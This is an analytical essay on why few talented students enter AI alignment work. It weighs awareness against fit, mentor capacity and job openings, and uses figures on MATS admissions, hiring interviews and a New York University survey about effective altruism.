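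The judges would be the weak point, because people in the field disagree about what good work is. In a comment on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a critic with grantmaking experience claimed that the typical MATS participant had become worse over several rounds, and that half of participants could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that this was wrong and that participants' technical ability had risen. Kidd valued research skill, while the critic valued an understanding of the risk. Yudkowsky would rather promise large rewards that are paid after good work appears. This would avoid having to predict who will succeed, but somebody would still have to decide which work was good.

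### How many apply and how many get in

MATS has become much harder to get into. Kidd reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows for that round, which implies roughly 2,300 applications.

In summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants, about as many as the year before, and made slightly more offers:

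| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS applicants could choose several tracks. About 6% of those who chose experimental research got an offer, compared with 5% for theory and 4% for policy and strategy.

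Programmes that need less money and less of each mentor's time can take more people. SPAR, which pairs part-time participants with mentors remotely and pays no stipend, accepted about 300 in one round in 2025. Introductory courses are even easier to get into. The alignment course that BlueDot Impact now runs accepted 76% of its applicants in 2022. Students can learn about alignment fairly easily, and face severe competition only when they want to do research under an experienced person. AI companies also offer some places directly, including Anthropic's fellowship.

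In summer 2026, 126 applicants to MATS got an offer and 2,077 did not. Not all of those 2,077 were suitable researchers. Mentors ranked only 63 of them, whom MATS put on a waiting list, so by the mentors' judgement the clear surplus of suitable applicants was about half the number of places. The true surplus was probably larger, since a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people. Kidd said that many of the people MATS rejected in an earlier round, when it accepted about 15%, were very proficient.

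Acceptance rates also count people once for each programme they apply to. Someone who applies to ten programmes that each accept 5% of applicants has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. The decisions aren't really independent, because weak applicants tend to be rejected everywhere, but the share of people who get into at least one programme may still be much higher than 5%.

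*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes the same puzzle in hiring, where posts stayed empty for months despite many applicants. It draws on 25 interviews, seven with heads of organisations and recruiters and 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Another regularly found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready to advance.

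This is partly because applications don't show who can do the job. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, candidates with impressive records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well.

Employers may also be turning away people who could do the work. Some would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. These questions favor candidates with exposure to the community and can make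 a capable outsider look like a poor fit.

Most of the applicants interviewed had worked in areas like policy, operations, law or communications, and many came forward after reading the interviewers' first article about hiring problems, so their experience is weak evidence about young technical researchers. It does show that unfilled posts and large numbers of applications aren't enough to establish whether suitable people are scarce or plentiful.

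### Mentors, managers and money

If places are the limit, telling more students about alignment adds few workers. Kidd estimates that the number of applicants to mentor at MATS grows 1.5-fold a year and the number of fellowship applicants grows faster, while the number of researchers in the field grows only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the field would be six times its present size in eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times its present size by then, which would take annual growth of 1.33-fold to 1.78-fold.

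*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff. At Kidd's estimated growth rate of 25% a year, the field would add about 155 in a year. MATS alone trained more people than that in 2025, in two rounds of about 100 fellows each. The comparison is rough, because the growth rate is an estimate, some fellows already worked in the field, and others continue at MATS for another six to 12 months. Still, an increase in the number of students who want to enter the field wouldn't by itself create jobs for them.

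Teichman's interviewees blamed a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality falls, and hiring too quickly may overwhelm an organisation's experienced staff. Some large organisations had room for more juniors but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

MATS's figures suggest that the number of willing mentors isn't the only limit on places. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 did so, and for the following winter MATS accepted only 27% of prospective mentors. Between summer 2025 and the *Summer 2026* programme, the number of mentors rose from 57 to 100, but the number of fellows rose only from 98 to 120. Some of the new mentors may have wanted only one fellow, or a shortage of money and staff may have limited the number of fellows.

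Kidd has said that employers have money but can't find people who meet their standards. In a fundraising comment, he described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving but asked for more money for larger rounds and an extra one in autumn 2026. These positions are compatible, because money can pay for another fellowship within months, but training a manager takes years. MATS did add the autumn round, and its announcement (2026) lists a new track for people who want to found organisations or help others enter the field.

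Exposure can raise the number of places if it reaches people who can supervise or manage others. A professor who takes up alignment can supervise several doctoral students, and an experienced engineering manager can relieve a researcher who manages 18 people. First-year students who hear a talk on alignment won't be able to do either for many years. This makes it more worrying that some experienced professionals give up after months of applications.

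More applicants can also improve the standard of those chosen. If ability follows a normal distribution among applicants, then:

average ability of those chosen = r × i

The average ability of the people selected is r times i, where r is the correlation between applicants' scores and their true ability, and i is the average score of those selected. Ability and scores are both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. If a programme accepts 5.7% of applicants, i is about 2.0. If the number of applicants doubles and the number of places stays the same, the acceptance rate falls to 2.85% and i rises to about 2.3. With an r of .5, the average ability of those selected rises from 1.0 to 1.14.

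That is a small gain from doubling the applicants, and it would be smaller if the newcomers were weaker on average. Raising r from .5 to .6 through better selection would help more, lifting the average to 1.2 with no extra applicants. These figures assume a normal distribution, in which extremes are rare. If a few people are far better than everyone else, as many believe is true of research, the benefit of wider exposure is larger.

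Mentors' ratings show no clear improvement so far. In the four rounds before summer 2026, MATS fellows averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share rated as high quality stayed between about 25% and 35%. This conflicts with Kidd's statement that mentor ratings had consistently increased. However, mentors may expect more as fellows improve, so ratings could stay steady even if fellows were getting better.

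### AI systems and junior research work

AI systems can now do much of the programming and routine experimentation that new researchers used to do. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents would soon write whole features for them. Kidd said in January 2026 that researchers had to be very proficient with these tools, and that some companies let candidates use AI in their programming interviews.

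This seems to have raised the standard that juniors have to meet. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and can tell it what to change. Juniors more often accept the result, and someone later has to rewrite it. The organisations Teichman interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research judgement who can direct AI systems and check their work.

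Predictions differ about which type of researcher will become more valuable. Most of the technical organisations expected it to be connectors, within two years, because AI would run more of the daily experiments and leave people to supply the ideas. Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most sought after within a year or two, because managing people and AI systems would become the scarce skill. Both predictions imply that skill at running experiments will matter less, though employers wanted it most in 2024.

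These forecasts deserve caution, because the predictions MATS's interviewees made in 2024 didn't consistently agree, and Teichman hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report held up. His impression was that employers still wanted iterators but increasingly expected them to have exceptional judgement or ideas of their own.

Automation could also make it harder to train senior researchers. Iterators develop judgement by running many experiments and seeing which fail. If AI systems run the experiments, organisations will have less reason to employ beginners, and fewer beginners will become the mentors that the field already lacks. But a student with a good idea can now test it without a team of engineers, and Kidd thinks young people have an advantage with tools that nobody has used for long.

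Some researchers hope to automate alignment research. Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment science at Anthropic, calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning a system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Critics argue that any system able to do the difficult parts would already be dangerous. The plan would also still need people who can tell whether the system's work is right, and Yudkowsky claims that hardly anyone can do this.

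## How much of the gap awareness can explain

A commenter on the New York University (NYU) survey, whom Caviola and colleagues addressed as Ben, estimated how many highly engaged members the effective altruism (EA) movement could still gain by reaching more students. The calculation has four steps:

1. At about 40 leading English-speaking universities, 8.8% of students are very sympathetic to EA, as at NYU.
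2. Perhaps 5% of those would be willing and able to take major action. That is about 0.4% of all students.
3. This comes to about 8,000 people under 30, or 400 graduates a year.
4. About 1,000 graduates of these universities under 30 were already highly engaged, so the movement had reached one in eight.

Only the 8.8% was measured, among 83 students at one university. The 5% is a guess, as Ben acknowledged, and so is the 1,000. Ben did not say how many young people study or have studied at the 40 universities, but the other figures imply about 1.8 million.

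The two totals in the third step are inconsistent. At 400 graduates a year, it would take 20 years to produce 8,000 people, but most people under 30 left university less than ten years ago. Counting the twelve year-groups aged 18 to 29 gives 4,800 people, and the movement had reached about one in five of them.

The guess of 1,000 is at least the right order of magnitude. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Moss, 2020) estimated that the movement had about 2,315 highly engaged members of all ages and backgrounds, and 6,500 active ones. The first figure relies on an estimate that the survey reached about 40% of highly engaged members.

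### What the guess of 5% implies

Ben noted that the answer depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of sympathetic people would take major action. If 10% would, the movement had reached only one in sixteen of its potential members, and if fewer than 1% would, it had already reached most of them.

The survey helps narrow this range. Ben's total implies about 160,000 sympathetic people under 30. If 14.5% of them know what EA is, as at NYU, that is about 23,000 people, and the 1,000 highly engaged members are 4.3% of that group. The guess of 5% is therefore close to the rate among sympathetic people who have heard of EA. We don't know what the rate would be among the other 137,000 if they heard of it.

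Each of Ben's scenarios implies something about those 137,000. In the last column of this table, 1 means that they are exactly as likely to act, once they hear, as the people who have already heard:

| Sympathetic people who would act | Potential highly engaged members | Already reached | Relative readiness of those who haven't heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 63% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 3,200 | 31% | 0.4 |
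| 5% | 8,000 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 6% | 2.5 |

The 10% scenario is hard to believe, because people who haven't heard of EA would have to be two and a half times as ready to act on it as those who have. It would be more plausible if the true number of engaged members were well above 1,000, or if many people who know of EA will act later. The 1% scenario requires people who haven't heard of EA to be only about a tenth as ready to act, so most of those who would act would already have heard of it. This matches Ben's objection to the survey, that the most proactive students find EA by themselves.

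### The ceiling at New York University

Another commenter used a simpler method that doesn't require guessing how many people would act. At NYU, 8.8% of students were sympathetic, and 1.3% were both sympathetic and aware of EA. Outreach there could therefore multiply the number of sympathetic students who know about EA by at most 6.7, by the commenter's calculation, or 6.9, using the unrounded counts of 83 and 12 students.

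Both counts are small, so the ceiling is uncertain. If the true share of sympathetic students who know EA is between 8% and 24%, the ceiling is between 4 and 12. Counting the 13 students who gave half-right explanations as aware lowers the ceiling to 3.3.

The commenter expected the real gain to be smaller, because sympathetic students who haven't found EA are probably less likely to become highly engaged. If h is the share of sympathetic students who have heard, and q is the relative readiness of the rest, then telling everyone would multiply the number who act by:

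1 + q × (1 − h) / h

With h at 14.5%, the gain is 6.9 if q is 1, about 4 if q is 0.5, and 1.6 if q is 0.1. The survey gives mixed evidence on q. Students who knew EA were no more likely than others to click a link at the end, which suggests that q is about 1. But all 12 sympathetic students who knew EA could imagine changing career, compared with 61% of the sympathetic students who didn't know it, which suggests that q is about 0.6 and the gain is 4.6.

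Reaching these students would also get harder as outreach grew. In *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Benjamin Todd recalls that at 80,000 Hours he often assumed that tripling an input, such as advice calls, would double the output. At that rate, a 6.9-fold gain would take about 21 times the effort. He also recalls that leaders in the movement typically estimated that ten times the resources would achieve three times the impact. By that estimate, the same gain would take nearly 60 times the effort. The person he was replying to doubted that returns fall so quickly, at least for a doubling of the workforce.

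### The same calculation for alignment

For alignment, it makes more sense to start with students in technical subjects than with students sympathetic to EA, because NYU students' sympathy with EA had little to do with how plausible they found the argument about AI. We can then apply the expression from the beginning, W = min(P, N × e × a × m × s), to one year's graduates in those subjects.

Assume that the 40 universities produce 20,000 technical graduates a year. Ben's figures imply about 91,000 graduates in all subjects, so this is a little over a fifth of them. The other inputs are:

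| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (e) | 5% | 20% | 50% | Rough range for technical students who know that alignment is paid work, at universities with a safety group |
| Agreement (a) | 20% | 40% | 60% | Low: NYU students who found the AI argument plausible. High: researchers who accepted Gates's first argument. Middle: halfway |
| Motivation (m) | 2% | 10% | 25% | High: researchers newly interested after Gates's interviews. Low: a tenth of that, because under a tenth of interested NYU students clicked the newsletter link. Middle: a guess |
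| Skill (s) | 10% | 25% | 50% | Low: MATS applicants whom a mentor ranked. Middle: those invited to a test or interview. High: a guess |
| Readiness of the newly exposed (q) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Guesses |
| Places (P) | 30 | 75 | 155 | High: a year's estimated growth in technical AI safety staff. Middle and low: guesses that half or a fifth of those jobs go to these graduates |

A readiness of 0.5 means that students who haven't heard of alignment are, once they hear of it, half as likely to become qualified candidates as students who already know of it.

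With every input at its middle value, 40 graduates a year become qualified candidates, and all of them find places. If every technical student learned about alignment, there would be 120 candidates for 75 places, so the number of new workers would rise from 40 to 75 a year.

In the next table, each row changes one input and keeps the rest at their middle values. The first number in each pair is new workers a year at the assumed level of exposure, and the second is new workers a year if every technical student knew of alignment:

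| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 → 75 | 75 → 75 |
| Agreement | 20 → 60 | 60 → 75 |
| Motivation | 8 → 24 | 75 → 75 |
| Skill | 16 → 48 | 75 → 75 |
| Readiness of the newly exposed | 40 → 56 | 40 → 75 |
| Places | 30 → 30 | 40 → 120 |

Universal exposure adds between 0 and 80 people a year, depending on the row. The largest gain comes from having more places. In the rows where exposure adds nobody, graduates who already know of alignment would fill every place.

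The number of places may be the weakest input. The estimate of 155 covers growth at organisations known to work on AI safety, but most safety papers at the main conferences now come from researchers outside them. A doctoral student who chooses a safety topic in an ordinary machine learning group doesn't need one of those 155 jobs. If openings in ordinary groups are plentiful, the number of places no longer limits growth, and universal exposure triples the number of workers in the middle case.

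Changing all the inputs together gives a much wider range. The 40 universities would produce less than one candidate a year with the four shares at their low values, and 750 with all four at their high values. The low figure is far too low for a field that adds more than a hundred technical staff a year. The high figure would mean about five qualified candidates for every new job from these universities alone. In 2026, MATS's mentors ranked only about three applicants for every two places, which is a much smaller surplus, though this ratio probably understates the true surplus.

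### Why the gap can't be divided between the causes

The gap can't be divided into a percentage due to lack of exposure, such as 30%, and a remainder due to lack of fit, because the proportions of students who pass each step multiply together.

Take 1,000 students, of whom 20% have heard of alignment. Of any group that hears, 10% are a good fit. Twenty students take up the work, and 980 don't. Now suppose that it were possible to remove both causes completely:

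- Removing lack of exposure first raises the number of workers from 20 to 100, a gain of 80. Removing lack of fit then adds the other 900.
- Removing lack of fit first raises the number from 20 to 200, a gain of 180. Removing lack of exposure then adds the other 800.

Exposure accounts for 8% of the gap in the first case and 82% in the second, though the students are the same. The separate gains of 80 and 180 add up to only 260. The remaining 720 students would take up the work only if both causes disappeared, and there is no factual basis for assigning them to either cause.

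Several rules can divide the gap between exposure and fit. Averaging over the two orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, attributes 45% of the gap to exposure. Comparing logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, attributes 41%. Both rules are consistent, and neither is more correct, because each uses a convention to divide the 720 students who lack both exposure and fit.

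The share of the gap that awareness appears to explain also depends on how many students are a good fit. If half were a good fit instead of a tenth, telling everyone would add 400 workers instead of 80, even with the same 20% already exposed. Someone who studies a university with many mathematically able, motivated students will therefore conclude that awareness matters a great deal, while someone who studies a less suitable group will conclude that it hardly matters, and both can be right about the students they studied.

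In the middle case for alignment, 40 of the 20,000 technical graduates go into the field each year. Universal exposure would raise that to 200, under the generous assumptions that newly exposed students are just as receptive as the others and that places are unlimited. A funder who wants the field to grow will care about this fivefold increase, but 99% of graduates would still do something else, so in this case lack of exposure explains little of why most talented students don't work on alignment.

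A funder can choose between options by comparing how many workers each would add for the same money, without working out how much of the gap each cause explains. In the middle case, raising exposure from 20% to 30% would add about ten workers a year, as long as places are available. Doubling motivation from 10% to 20% would produce 40 more candidates, but only 35 could find places, and nobody has shown how to double it.

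### More outreach to students

Caviola and colleagues thought student outreach should probably grow a lot, but were unsure how much and in what form. They suggested that the remaining students might need to encounter the ideas more often and in more depth, and to see different kinds of people taking them seriously. That would take more resources per student than the outreach that worked for current members.

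Rethink Priorities gives a similar reason for measuring awareness, since the result could justify scaling outreach up or down, including for particular groups such as students at top universities. The NYU figures suggest scaling up. One reader of the survey concluded that outreach could be a few times larger before it ran short of sympathetic students, and that it might be reasonable to stop when half of all students knew of EA.

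The case for spreading awareness of alignment is strongest at universities where few people know of the field. In the table of sensitivities, raising exposure to 100% adds 65 workers when it starts at 5% and none when it starts at 50%. This favours starting a group at a university that has none over enlarging a well-known one, unless the existing group can offer something other than awareness.

The way outreach is done may matter as much as the amount. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* objects to organisers who introduce people to EA from prepared scripts and track students in the kind of database sales teams use. Its author found this off-putting and suspected that many promising students would too. The essay also argues that many EA jobs are flooded with applicants, while outreach may be driving away people with scarcer talents. Those it lists above AI expertise include founding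 organisations and dealing well with people one-on-one. If this is right, a larger programme of the same kind could raise exposure but lower the average fit of those who stay.

### Mass media instead

Matthew Yglesias, in *All of Matthew Yglesias's Comments + Replies*, took almost the opposite lesson from the survey. He argued that if many students would like EA but have never heard of it, the movement needs to be more prominent in the news, because people who keep seeing the term will eventually look it up. He admitted that as a journalist he was biased. His example was Carrick Flynn, whose 2022 campaign for Congress in Oregon led to articles that mentioned his connection with EA.

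Chris Leong replied that he didn't really know anyone who had got into EA through a newspaper article. That is weak evidence, because there had been few articles, and other readers pointed out that people had found EA through books, radio and podcasts. A better test came a few months later, when the collapse of FTX put EA in newspapers around the world. Rethink Priorities found no reliable increase in awareness of EA afterwards. The coverage was mostly about fraud, so it may have given readers little reason to look up the ideas, but it did repeat the name, which is how Yglesias thought coverage would help.

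AI risk has since received much more mass coverage, but Yglesias's argument would apply better to coverage of alignment research, because a student who searches for "AI alignment" will quickly find courses and job advertisements.

The value of broad coverage depends mainly on the few readers who become highly engaged. Respondents to the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* thought that about 19 million people should ideally visit EA's main websites in the next year, roughly as many as had ever visited them. They also judged one highly engaged member to be worth about 10,000 people who had read something substantial about EA, such as a long article, not counting any who later became highly engaged themselves. By that estimate, if more than one reader in 10,000 becomes highly engaged, most of the benefit comes from those readers. Ben's estimate for students at leading universities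 is equivalent to 44 in 10,000, but that is the share who could become engaged, and a single article would convert far fewer.

### Motivation and openings

An organiser who responded to the NYU survey found that most members of university EA groups drift away and take jobs with fairly low impact, even after a full course of reading and discussion. These students had heard the ideas and mostly agreed with them, so more exposure wouldn't have helped. An organiser at Georgia Tech listed the main reasons: students didn't prioritise the problems that EA recommends, didn't want to change their plans, lacked the skills for internships and jobs, or couldn't find openings that suited them. Another reader suggested that students may apply for many jobs, a few of them high-impact, and accept another offer before the high-impact employers have decided.

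These reasons need different remedies. Faster hiring and more places would help students who apply and then accept something else, but not those who never wanted to change their plans.

How motivation varies between people also matters. One commenter suspected that a few people are prepared to devote their lives to helping others and nearly everyone else will help only when it requires little sacrifice, with few in between. If so, trying to persuade the large group to make big sacrifices will mostly fail, and the best way to find the small group is to tell many people about the problem. If motivation varies more smoothly, many students are close to switching to alignment, and a better salary, a mentor or a job nearer home could be enough for some of them. No survey described so far shows which is true.

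Well-paid openings could attract people from both groups, including some who care little about the purpose of the work. But adding good openings becomes harder as a field grows. Todd points out that the first 100 people in a movement can take the 100 best opportunities, while the next 900 must choose from what is left. Kidd and others think AI safety could grow many times over before useful projects run out, so this may be less of a problem there than in a mature field.

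Todd thinks that general EA movement building became less attractive relative to direct work on AI between 2022 and 2024, because people came to expect powerful AI much sooner. A first-year student who hears about alignment today may need several years to become a researcher, while an experienced engineer who needs only an opening could start within months. But Todd also argues that building organisations and movements can multiply a person's impact about tenfold, which could justify the wait even if the results might come too late.
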